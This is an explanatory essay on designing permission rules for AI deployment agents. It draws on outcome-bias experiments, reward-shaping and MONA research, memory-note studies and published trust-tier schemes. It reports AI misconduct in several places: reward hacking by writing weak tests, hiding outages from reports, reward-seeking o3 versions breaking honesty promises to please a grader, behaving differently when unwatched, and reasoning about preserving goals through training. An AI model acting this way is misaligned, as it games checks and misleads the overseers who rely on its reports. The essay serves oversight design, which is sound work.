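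Most agents chose the better lottery anyway. In the first pair, 70.5% did so, compared with 75% of agents whose principals decided in advance. That difference could easily be due to chance. In the second pair, the figures were 68.5% and 81.6%, which is stronger evidence that the bias influenced some choices. Even among the 42 agents who expected to gain from the worse lottery in the first pair, 62% chose the better one.

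Loewenfeld says altruism doesn't explain this well and suspects that many agents hadn't thought about the bonus before they chose. They took about 15 seconds to make a first choice, and later took 55 seconds to enter their expectations about the bonuses. After stating those expectations, agents who did well on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to choose the worse lottery when they expected it to pay. The danger may therefore be greatest when a sophisticated agent works for an unsophisticated principal. A capable AI agent and a hurried reviewer could fit that description, but everyone in this experiment was human and most were undergraduates.

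Each principal-agent pair also interacted only once, so principals could not see how their bonuses affected later choices. In *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, Loewenfeld (2025) planned a follow-up in which agents face four lottery tasks, choose 15 times in each for the same principal, and learn after each choice whether they got the bonus. Principals can also revise their bonuses after seeing a summary of them, which should help show whether the bias is a mistake they would want to correct. The registry entry, *Outcome Bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting 3* (Loewenfeld, 2025), listed the trial as completed in February 2026 but gave no results.

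Outcome bias can also weaken an incentive without reversing it, as Brownback and Kuhn point out. Each extra winning number cost a worker 50 cents. They estimate that when employers set the punishment after seeing the roll, an extra number reduced it by only about 47 cents: 36 cents directly and another 11 on average because a winning roll was more likely. When employers set the punishment before the roll, the reduction was 57 cents, apparently enough to make the effort worthwhile.

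### Hard cases and hidden outages

An outcome rule with the right penalty can still discourage useful work if the agent doesn't share the full benefit. Suppose moving a database is worth 30 units to the company and has a 10% chance of causing an outage. The agent earns 5 units for completing any task. With D = 100, the expected penalty is 10 units, so the move is worth −5 to the agent. It will decline if it can, and the company will miss an average gain of 20.

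Surgeons face a similar problem when authorities publish their patients' death rates. A death damages the surgeon's record, but the surgeon may get little credit for accepting a patient others refused. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing results for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. The economist David Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that this led providers to favour healthier patients, and that sicker patients fared worse.

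Adjusting for difficulty can make database moves worthwhile for the agent while preserving its reason to be careful. The company could credit the agent with 10 units for every move, equal to the harm it expects from a careful agent, and still deduct 100 for an outage. Each move would then be worth 5 units to the agent. But a similar credit of 2 units for each cosmetic change would make those changes worth making again. Adjusting for difficulty therefore removes the outcome rule's main advantage over a process rule, which is that it limits how often the agent takes risks. The company needs another way to limit tasks that aren't worth doing.

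A penalty that is too large can also make agents defensive, so that they wait when they should deploy. But outcome bias can have the opposite effect and discourage precautions. Loewenfeld imagines a politician deciding whether to build a dike. Floods are rare, so the dike will probably look like a waste of money at the next election, even if building it was the right decision. An agent that holds back risky changes has the same problem.

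The third danger is concealment. An agent that can restore the old version within a minute might omit a short outage from its report. If it hides four outages in five, a penalty of 100 units averages only 20 per outage. That is below 25, so the agent again gains by skipping the checks. The company could punish concealment more severely, but if it discovers only half the hidden outages, the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed 200 units. It would do better to count outages with monitoring software that the agent can't alter. The people who run the agent may also be tempted to hide outages, like Brownback and Kuhn's workers, who revealed good luck more readily than bad.

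### Conformity and paperwork

A process rule depends on watching what the agent does, and that can make its decisions worse. In *The wrong kind of transparency*, the economist Andrea Prat (2002) studies experts who want to appear able, and distinguishes between seeing what they do and seeing the consequences. Seeing their actions can lead them to conform. In a later version, Prat (2004) explains that they have an incentive to ignore useful private information and act as people expect an able expert to act.

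Suppose 30% of changes of a certain kind are faulty. Half of the agents are experts who always recognise a faulty change, and half are novices who judge correctly 60% of the time. No agent knows which kind it is. Experts hold back 30% of changes, while novices hold back 46% because they raise false alarms. A reviewer who sees only what an agent did will put the probability that it is an expert at 39% if it held the change back and 56% if it deployed the change.

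An agent that suspects a change is faulty has a 63% chance of being right, but it will look more expert if it deploys the change anyway. If every agent deploys for this reason, faulty changes go live and the reviewer can no longer tell experts from novices, since they all do the same thing. Prat identifies both problems, worse decisions and less accurate evaluation of experts. Whether they occur depends on what kind of private information the experts have.

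Prat also finds that seeing actions and seeing consequences complement each other. In the example, suppose the company tries every held change on a test copy, so the reviewer learns whether the agent was right. The agent then has a 63% chance of being right if it follows its suspicion and a 37% chance if it ignores it, so an agent that wants to look expert will hold the change back. Hiding results from the person who scores a decision protects against outcome bias, but someone still needs to compare the agent's warnings with what happened.

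An AI agent's information may be less private than a human expert's. If a test result caused the suspicion, the reviewer can find that result in the decision record. The pressure to conform is stronger when the agent relies on something it learned in training and can't point to evidence.

An agent can also satisfy a process rule by documenting steps it didn't take. On the six-question review, for example, it might earn full marks for considering alternatives by writing a sentence about them, even if it never weighed them. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* develops the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that transparency makes people conceal their real reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen writes about experts who answer to the general public. A reviewer who understands software is harder to satisfy with an invented reason, but may still reward an agent for writing the kind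 of explanation reviewers like.

Managers may do something similar. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability in management, describes "policy bolstering", in which people who have to justify a decision favour their own group's way of deciding. In an advertising agency, for example, research staff tend to prefer numbers and creative staff tend to prefer empathy and personal judgement. Asking both groups to justify their choices can make it harder for them to agree and may not improve the decision.

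Experiments on accountability don't clearly favour either rule. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found in 1996 that people made better judgments when they expected to explain their procedure than when they expected to answer for the result. Patil and colleagues conclude that experimental psychologists have emphasised the benefits of process accountability but paid too little attention to what people infer from a demand for accountability about how their evaluators see them. Someone who has to justify every step may conclude that their boss doesn't trust them. Another paper, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, reports no benefit from process accountability.

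The strongest evidence for outcome accountability comes from a forecasting tournament that Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2017. For ten months, more than a thousand people were randomly assigned to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning or both. Those who answered for accuracy made more accurate forecasts than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped others. People who answered for both forecast more accurately than the reasoning group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

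Forecasters in a tournament answer many questions and eventually learn the right answers, so they can improve by studying their results. An agent that causes one outage in 50 careful deployments has much less to learn from, and may never find out which of its successful deployments nearly failed.

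## What a learning agent takes from a promotion or demotion

A demotion changes how an agent behaves only if something carries it into the agent's later decisions. There are four ways this can happen:

| Route | What carries the result forward | How luck can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | The agent may see too few results to tell luck from skill |
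| Stored memory | The agent reads notes from earlier runs | One unlucky run can become a standing rule |
| Selection among versions | The company keeps some versions and drops others | The luckiest version may win |
| The agent's own reasoning | The agent knows the rule and considers it when choosing | The agent may expect reviewers to judge it by results |

Without any of these, a careless agent will skip the checks as often as before once it gets its permissions back.

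### How many results it takes

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for each attempt. Its developers then adjust the weights to make the choices that led to higher rewards more likely. Suppose they train the deployment agent on the company's gains and losses. A deployment with checks is worth 3 units more on average than one without. But if the agent tries each kind once, the unchecked deployment earns more about 94% of the time, because it earns 1 unit more when nothing breaks.

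Luck averages out over many attempts. The variance of the reward, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

100² × 0.02 × 0.98 = 196 with checks

100² × 0.06 × 0.94 = 564 without checks

With n deployments of each kind, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(760 / n). The true difference of 3 units is two standard errors when

3 = 2 × √(760 / n)

which gives n ≈ 338, or about 340 deployments of each kind. By then the careless deployments would have the higher average only about 2% of the time.

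Training can supply that many attempts quickly. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) trained a small open model for 100 steps, using 512 attempts in each step. An agent that learns only from its own live deployments, at ten a week, would need more than a year to collect 340 of each kind. But if training uses a simulated website that never fails under heavy traffic, the agent will learn to treat some risky changes as safe.

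More attempts also won't help if the training method plays down rare losses. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) gives the formula for a common method called GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt gets a score relative to the group:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In a group of eight attempts, four with checks and four without, nothing breaks 72% of the time, and each unchecked attempt then scores +1 and each checked attempt −1. If one unchecked attempt brings the site down, it scores −2.6, but the other three still score slightly more than the checked ones. The outage also increases the standard deviation that the formula divides by, which shrinks the penalty. Averaged over all possible outcomes for such a group, a checked attempt scores about −0.67, so training would push the agent towards skipping the checks no matter how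 long it continued.

Without the division, checked attempts would average 1.5 units above the group. Larger groups also help. An equally split group of 100 attempts has at least one outage 98% of the time, and the checked attempts score higher on average.

### Rewarding the result or the steps

Outcome supervision, the training counterpart of an outcome rule, rewards a whole run according to its result. Process supervision, the counterpart of a process rule, rewards each step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that a learner under outcome supervision may see every step, but can tell whether a step was right only from differences in the results that follow.

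A reviewer's judgement of the step itself can teach much faster. With the cautious error rates suggested earlier, an AI reviewer flags 50% of careless deployments and 10% of careful ones. Those rates differ by two standard errors when

0.4 = 2 × √(0.34 / n)

or after about nine deployments of each kind. But if the reviewer makes the same mistake every time, further training will only teach the agent that mistake more thoroughly.

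Much of the early work on this choice used mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that outcome feedback produced correct final answers with few labels, but process feedback, or an approximation of it, was better for producing sound reasoning. The paper recommends outcome feedback when the result can be evaluated reliably and completely, and process feedback otherwise.

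In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained models to grade solutions to maths problems. They used the same solutions for every comparison and changed only the feedback. The models that learned from step-by-step feedback did better with every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain at about 8% and notes that labelling the steps took a lot of work.

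Lucky successes may account for part of that gain. Checking only the final answer gives full marks to flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right number, and Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that their problem set probably exaggerates this weakness. So they also tried outcome feedback from a large grading model, which worked noticeably better than checking the final answer but still did worse than step-by-step feedback.

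Experiments in mathematics are an incomplete guide to overseeing agents, because correct reasoning in mathematics always leads to the right answer. They can show the harm of rewarding lucky successes, but they include no sound decisions that turn out badly, as when a properly checked deployment brings the site down.

It's also harder to say whether an agent's individual action was correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that developers of process rewards for agents often have to estimate correctness from the eventual results, so a reward that looks like process supervision can still depend on luck. The paper also warns that an agent may learn to exploit a learned grader, which is another reason to use a rule checker where one is enough.

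Several later papers give reasons to keep outcome rewards. According to *VeriGate* (2026), these rewards are reliable and hard to exploit when a trustworthy program determines the result, whereas learned process graders can be biased. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that process feedback can lead models to reason longer than necessary.

Outcome rewards can even improve a model's ability to judge steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained graders only on whether solutions reached the right answer, and found that they could also get better at spotting faulty steps. One model, which already had a strong tendency to check its work step by step, kept improving at judging both whole solutions and individual steps. Another quickly got better at predicting whether a whole solution was right, but later got worse at judging the steps. A company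 that trains its AI reviewer on results alone should therefore keep testing whether it can spot planted faults.

Process rewards can also lead to worse results when reviewers rank the options wrongly. To avoid this, according to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), every course of action that earns the most total process reward must also give the best expected outcome. If reviewers score a worse option higher, training leads the agent to it, and if they score both options the same, the agent may settle on either.

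Suppose a reviewer using the six questions gives 12 points each to a checked deployment and to waiting for approval. On an ordinary day the deployment is worth 3 units and waiting is worth 1.5, but the scores give the agent no reason to prefer deploying. If the reviewer takes a point off the deployment because the agent didn't write down its estimate of the risk, the agent will learn in training to wait.

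One remedy, potential-based shaping, is to reward progress in a way that cancels out over the whole run. For example, the agent could gain a point when the checks pass and lose it at the end of the run, whatever happens. The point guides the agent during the run without changing which option is best overall. But the final reward still depends on the outcome, which is partly luck.

### Approval before the result

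Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training an agent on an overseer's forecast of how useful each step will be. They were concerned about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. The method changes what the agent tries to maximise at each step:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's forecast of the step's usefulness

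The agent can still learn to plan ahead, because the overseer approves of steps it expects to be useful later. But the agent has no incentive to take a step whose only benefit is a higher reward from a later evaluation.

In one experiment, an agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It could make the coding easier by writing tests that were correct but too simple. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to do this and earned high rewards, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned lower rewards but wrote better code, although both agents had received the same feedback on each step.

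In another experiment, an agent had to summarise loan applications and then decide on them without considering the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. The agent trained in the ordinary way used nationality anyway, and changing only the nationality on an application greatly reduced the agent's score. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it did about as well as possible without that information. Penalising a model's visible reasoning can teach it to hide what it is doing rather than stop.

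The advantage disappeared when approval depended on results. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from the agent's summary, then used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to let nationality influence the decision. A company that trains an agent on reviewers' scores should therefore use the scores they gave before learning the result. If reviewers adjust their scores after an outage, the outcome becomes part of the reward again.

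There is a case for also showing overseers the consequences. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce flattery by letting overseers see a simulated outcome of the AI's advice. Flattery needs only one step, so MONA doesn't prevent it. An agent can still earn approval by making a bad step sound promising. Farquhar and colleagues would rather find other ways to stop such tricks than reward agents on outcomes.

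MONA also gives up some good strategies that people wouldn't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer judging the move beforehand would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring first.

If an agent that deploys software learned only from its reviewers' approval, how much the company would lose would depend on how well the reviewers understand the work. They can probably predict whether running the checks is worthwhile, but they may be less able to judge a new way of testing. The agent could then abandon a good method before anyone has seen how well it works.

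### Lessons written after bad luck

Some agents write notes after a run and read them before the next one. If an agent bases a note on a single result, the effects of luck don't average out.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, measured how a note written after a chance failure affects the next decision. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that did the same job at the same cost, and a log of how often each had worked. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its recorded runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. The experiment then went like this:

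1. A scripted agent uses one of the tools. The script also fixes whether the run succeeds or fails with a temporary error.
2. A model writes a lesson from the run. It follows the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system that has one set for successes and another for failures.
3. A new session of the same model gets the log, the result of the previous run and one note. The note is either that lesson or a substitute, such as an irrelevant fact.
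4. The new session names the tool it would use first in the next run.

In one sample task, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145. Another failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, which is no reason to switch to a tool that works 60% of the time. Nakayashiki built every task so that no single further result would change which tool was better.

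When the models read the lesson from a chance failure of the better tool, they chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs. The rate was 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead, and also 0.4% when they read a lesson written as if the run had succeeded. In a task like the sample, choosing the worse tool in 11.6% of runs would lower the overall success rate by nearly 3 percentage points.

The 11 models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the comparison, and the effect on Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna was small. The lesson had a stronger effect on the other six. After a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 4.3% of the time with an irrelevant note, and the other five never did. Here is how often they chose it after reading a lesson, including the results for two changed sets of instructions:

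| Model | Original instructions | Same instructions for success and failure | Writer told to judge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% |

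Not all of these choices were clear mistakes. In half of the tasks, the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events, and the lesson increased use of the worse tool by only about 4 percentage points. In the other half, the increase was about 18 points. Without that note, it might be reasonable to suspect that the better tool was still broken. But the lesson added no evidence about the tools to what the new session already had.

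The lesson mattered only when the agent was also told of the failure. When Nakayashiki paired the same lesson with news that the previous run had succeeded, the agent chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. Nobody tested a note that recorded the failure without advice, so part of the effect may have come from mentioning the failure twice.

In three lessons that Nakayashiki printed in full, the writer advised switching tools after an error during a run. The next session applied that advice at the start of a new run, before anything had gone wrong. The study doesn't show how common this was. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that a single failure "does not show the selection was wrong", and the session that read it kept using the better tool.

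The lesson from a lucky success with the worse tool had no comparable effect. Models chose that tool again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The log gave them good reason not to repeat the choice. ReasoningBank's instructions may also explain part of the difference, because after a failure the model has to work out what went wrong and how to prevent it, which implies that something needs to change.

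In one version of the changed instructions, the writer had to consider whether the decision was sound given what was known before the result, and recommend something different only if it wasn't. In another, the writer got the same instructions after both successes and failures, and could say that nothing needed to change. Both versions reduced the average effect, but neither worked for every model. Nakayashiki tested them only with meaningless failures, so they might also discourage an agent from learning that a tool really has broken.

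Even if a deployment agent with such a memory always runs the checks, it has an 87% chance of causing at least one outage in 100 deployments. If the company demotes it and saves only "permissions reduced after outage" in its memory, later sessions may take that as a reason to avoid sound deployments. A fuller note might record that the checks had run, that 2% of checked deployments cause an outage anyway, and that the review found no fault.

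### Keeping the version that did best

A company can also change its agents' behaviour by choosing which versions to keep. Suppose it tries a careful version and a careless one for 20 deployments each and keeps whichever earns more. It will keep the careless one about 43% of the time. If it tries one careful version alongside ten careless ones, the careful one earns the most only about 2% of the time, because at least one careless version usually avoids an outage. Nakayashiki cites a 2026 study of robot agents in which developers could likewise promote a revised version because of a lucky run.

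Selection also spreads traits that nobody meant to reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a simple simulated learner chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on a hidden measure of quality, and each action had a trait that did not affect the reward. During training, the trait became more common when it tended to accompany high quality and less common when it tended to accompany poor quality.

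The same paper uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, to track such changes in small language models. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with success / average success

Covariance is positive when two things tend to rise together. If the versions a company keeps under its outcome rule also happen to write long reports, the company will end up with agents that write long reports.

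An overseer therefore has to look at what else the successful versions have in common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers hope developers can use it to find the causes of unwanted traits and deal with them directly. For a deployment agent, such a measurement might show whether a falling outage rate comes from better checking or from turning down difficult work.

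### When an agent aims at the reviewer

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to work out what its grader will reward and do that, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their definition of a grader includes a monitor that watches a model in use, so it would cover a reviewer under a process rule.

A good record can't rule out reward-seeking if the grader rewards what the developers want. One agent may run the checks to prevent outages, and another may run them because it expects the reviewer to look for them. Their logs will look the same as long as both expect a review.

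Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents that described opposite preferences, then compared how the copies behaved. In one coding test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise of honesty to its supervisor. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed this. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning without safety training:

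| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it thought the grader wanted, even though the leadership wanted the opposite. Across 14 coding tests, models also sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and found that beliefs about the grader changed its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

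Without any invented documents, the late version of o3 broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded task completion. It was much more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This suggests that, under a process rule, an agent like this might run the checks reliably if it believes reviewers look for them, but skip them when it expects no review.

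It isn't clear how common this tendency is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A plausible reason, given by Højmark and colleagues, is that aiming at the grader works in many settings. If so, adding more kinds of tasks to an agent's training may not remove the problem.

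Rewarding good conduct can still have broad benefits. OpenAI reported that training a model on realistic scenarios to be truthful and open to correction, among other things, improved its results on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced this on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, including on subjects outside the training data, but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room for improvement.

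A model may also reason about how its current actions will affect later training. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed this in the model's written reasoning without trying to elicit it. GLM-5.3 sometimes considered that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely. In those examples it appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them.

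These experiments concern graders and training rather than permissions, so they can't show how strongly an agent would react to a possible demotion. A company could test that on its own agent in an isolated copy of the website. In half of the sessions, it would tell the agent that any outage leads to demotion, and in the other half, that only skipping the checks does. It would compare how often the agent checks, waits or declines a change. To see whether the agent's behavior depends on being watched, the company could repeat the test, telling the agent that nobody will review those deployments.

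Højmark and colleagues avoided putting the grader's preferences in the instructions, partly because a capable model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. This risk matters less if the company plans to state its real rule in the agent's instructions anyway. The agent could still notice that the website is a copy, so the company should compare the test results with behaviour in its live deployments after the rule takes effect.

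## Writing the rule for changing permissions

The company that runs the deployment agent could fit its whole rule on one page:

1. Software outside the agent imposes a temporary hold when an outage has no known cause, when the agent exceeds its authority, or when a count of warnings crosses a fixed line.
2. Within two working days, a reviewer who doesn't know the result scores the decision. The hold ends after five working days unless a named manager renews it and writes down why.
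3. The company demotes the agent only if the review confirms an unsound decision that the agent is likely to repeat, or if its results fail a test that the company chose in advance.
4. The restriction covers only the actions where the fault could recur, but it applies to every copy of the agent that shares the fault.
5. The agent gets its permissions back by passing a test for that fault, and a person signs the change.
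6. Reviewers score every deployment that caused an outage and a random 10% of the others.
7. The agent's instructions state the rule, and any training uses the scores that reviewers gave before they knew the results.

The deadlines and the 10% suit an agent that makes about ten deployments a week. A company with faster or more dangerous agents would choose different figures.

### Temporary holds

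The company can impose a hold before it knows whether the agent was at fault, because the purpose of a hold is to limit danger. In the running example, waiting for approval is better once the chance of an outage after a checked deployment passes 3.5%. Until the company knows why the site went down, it can't be confident that the risk is below 3.5%. A severe outage can justify a faster and wider hold, because another one like it would do more damage.

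The deadline matters because holds are easy to forget. Making a careful agent wait for approval loses the company 1.5 units per deployment. Over three months, or about 130 deployments, that comes to 195 units, nearly as much as two outages.

A hold also has to cover work already in the queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trading order that the system approves and queues shortly before it lowers the agent's trading limit. The proposed system numbers each version of the agent's permissions and rejects any action that carries an old number. Similarly, a deployment the company approved at 2:00 shouldn't go live at 3:00 if a hold began at 2:30.

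The agent should have no part in imposing or lifting the hold. tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, points out that an agent that has already gone wrong can't be relied on to help with its own recovery. It also reserves automatic action for more serious problems. Milder ones, such as a slow rise in how often people override the agent, go to the team, which has 24 hours to assess them.

### Who reviews, and what counts as evidence

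Different people should trim the log, score the decision on the six questions, and add up the damage. The manager who decides on a lasting change uses the first score and the replays, and doesn't need to know what the outage cost. A small company can combine some of these jobs, as long as the person who scores the decision doesn't know the outcome.

The strongest evidence for a demotion is a log that shows the fault, together with replays in which the agent often repeats it. A flag from an AI reviewer is only a reason for a person to read the log. Without a confirmed fault, results can justify a demotion only when there are enough of them to reach the limit of a sequential test. Before demoting an agent on results alone, the company should check that the outages had no common cause.

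*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* similarly says one odd action doesn't prove that an agent has failed, since the agent may have good reason to change its mind. It suggests waiting for a minor oddity to recur or for a second source of evidence, but acting at once when credible evidence points to something severe.

### Responses to the four combinations

| Decision and result | Immediate response | Lasting change | What the agent learns |
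|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, and the site stays up | None | None; the case counts towards promotion | The decision was sound |
| Sound, but the site goes down (unlucky failure) | Hold until someone finds the cause; repair the site and improve the tests | None from this case; the outage joins the running count | The decision was sound, and 2% of checked deployments fail anyway |
| Unsound, but the site stays up (lucky success) | Hold if the agent could repeat the fault before the review ends | A fix or restriction that matches the fault | What it should have done, and why |
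| Unsound, and the site goes down | Hold; repair the site | The same as for a lucky success | The same as for a lucky success |

The immediate responses differ because the results pose different levels of danger. Lasting changes to the agent's permissions depend on the quality of its decision, unless the outage reveals a second fault, such as the agent having no way to restore the old version.

Reasonable overseers will still disagree about some cases. Suppose an agent skips the checks once, and replays show that it does so 3% of the time. Leaving its permissions unchanged is worth 2.91 units per deployment, compared with 1.5 for requiring approval, so most overseers would just coach it. But if skipping the checks also carried a 1% chance of deleting a database worth 10,000 units, the average loss would rise by 3 units per deployment. An overseer who found that 1% plausible would then be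 right to require approval.

Overseers may also disagree about whether results alone should ever lead to a demotion. A rule needs a clause allowing this if reviewers miss half of the bad decisions, because some careless agents will pass every review. An overseer with excellent reviewers could leave the clause out.

When a hold should end is also a matter of judgement. The rule above restores the agent's permissions if nobody finishes the review on time, so that a careful agent doesn't lose them because reviewers neglected its case. For irreversible actions, many overseers would prefer the hold to continue.

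### How narrow should the change be?

Suppose an agent skips the checks in 90 of 100 replays. If the company does nothing, each deployment is worth 0.3 units on average. Requiring approval for everything raises that to 1.5. If the company instead sets its deployment tool to reject any change that hasn't passed the checks, and the agent runs them, the average rises to 3. This remedy is both narrower and better, as long as skipping the checks is the agent's only fault. Reviewers should look for other faults, since an agent that ignores one precaution may ignore more.

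When no technical block is available, the company can still restrict one kind of work. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) attaches trust to each skill separately, so an agent that handles database migrations badly could keep its right to make text changes. A restriction can also lower a limit without removing a permission. In one trading example in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization*, the agent loses its right to trade alone with real money when the market is disrupted. It can still analyse shares, make recommendations and, with a person's approval, place practice orders of up to $1,000.

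### Giving permissions back

If an agent doesn't learn, the length of its demotion is no evidence that it has improved. After fixing the instructions or changing the model, the company should replay the decisions that went wrong. A hundred replays without a skipped check would show that the agent now skips checks at most about 3% of the time from those starting points. The company can also gather evidence during the demotion, because the agent still prepares each deployment before asking for approval and reviewers can see whether it ran the checks first. If the agent does learn, the demotion should also last for more than ten deployments, or the agent will still benefit overall from skipping the checks.

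*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a similar test for promotion, which an agent must pass again after a demotion. The agent's work must rarely need correction, it must need correction less often than it did three review periods earlier, and a person must authorise the promotion. Taken literally, the second condition would block an agent that has never needed correction, because its record can't improve. A company should require a low error rate, whether or not the rate is falling.

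Good results shouldn't raise an agent's permissions without limit. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a ceiling that only the user can raise. Below it, permissions can fall freely but rise only on evidence. The paper warns that this requirement offers no security if the agent can manufacture the evidence, so the company has to keep test results and permission records where the agent can't edit them. In Larsen and Moghaddam's design, for example, AI agents can't write to the fields that record how far people trust each skill.

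When the company discovers that a demotion was a mistake, it should correct the agent's record as well as its permissions, so that the next manager doesn't count the demotion against the agent.

### What the agent is told

The agent's instructions might include this passage: "You can lose deployment rights for skipping a required check, even if nothing breaks, but not for a single outage after a properly checked deployment. Report every outage, including those you repair yourself." The first sentence makes clear that the agent's conduct matters more than luck, and the second discourages it from hiding short outages.

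The instructions should also say that reviewers may read any deployment, without revealing which ones they will choose, because a reward-seeking agent may run the checks only when it expects someone to look. Deciding how much of the scoring sheet to share is harder. An agent can learn from a detailed sheet what good work involves, but also what to write in its log to earn points. One compromise is to publish the standard of conduct and keep the reviewers' detailed prompts private.

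If the agent keeps notes between runs, a reviewer should write the note about an outage, or at least correct the one the agent wrote. Nakayashiki's experiment showed how easily a model can turn one chance failure into a bad rule.

### Three published designs

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a scheme in which each agent gets a score from 0 to 100 for its last 50 actions. The score puts it in one of four tiers:

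| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write as well, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies going to reviewers |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Anything, with audits only afterwards |

The scheme scores both results and conduct. Accuracy, measured against the expected outcome, makes up 25% of the score. Safety, consistency and compliance (20% each) and efficiency (15%) make up the rest, and these mostly describe how the agent works.

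Every agent starts on probation. To move up, its score has to stay at least five points above the next tier's lower limit for a full window of 50 actions. It moves down as soon as its score falls below its tier's range. It also moves down if its safety score drops below a separate minimum or if the system detects malicious instructions in its input.

The separate minimum prevents good marks elsewhere from making up for dangerous behaviour, but high scores can still offset other faults. With these weights, an agent that scored zero for compliance and full marks for everything else would have 80 points and count as trusted.

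Luck matters most for agents near a tier boundary. If accuracy is the share of actions that succeed, one unlucky outage in 50 actions lowers the score by half a point. That would barely affect an agent on 95 points, but an agent on 91 would immediately lose its tier and need 96 points to regain it.

Operators affect the agent's safety score when they reject its proposals. If they reject 30%, the score can't exceed 70. This makes sensible use of what operators know, but they may reject more proposals after an outage, and outcome bias would then affect a score that appears to measure conduct. AWS offers the weights and tiers as a template and reports no test of how well they separate careful agents from careless ones.

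Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should automatically lose its active permissions if its reputation drops suddenly or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour. Any permissions it has passed on to other agents would end too. Whether this is an outcome rule depends on how the company measures reputation. One option they describe is a permanent ledger that mainly records whether the agent completed each task, met the deadline and produced good work. Another is to score how clearly the agent reasoned and whether it followed safety protocols.

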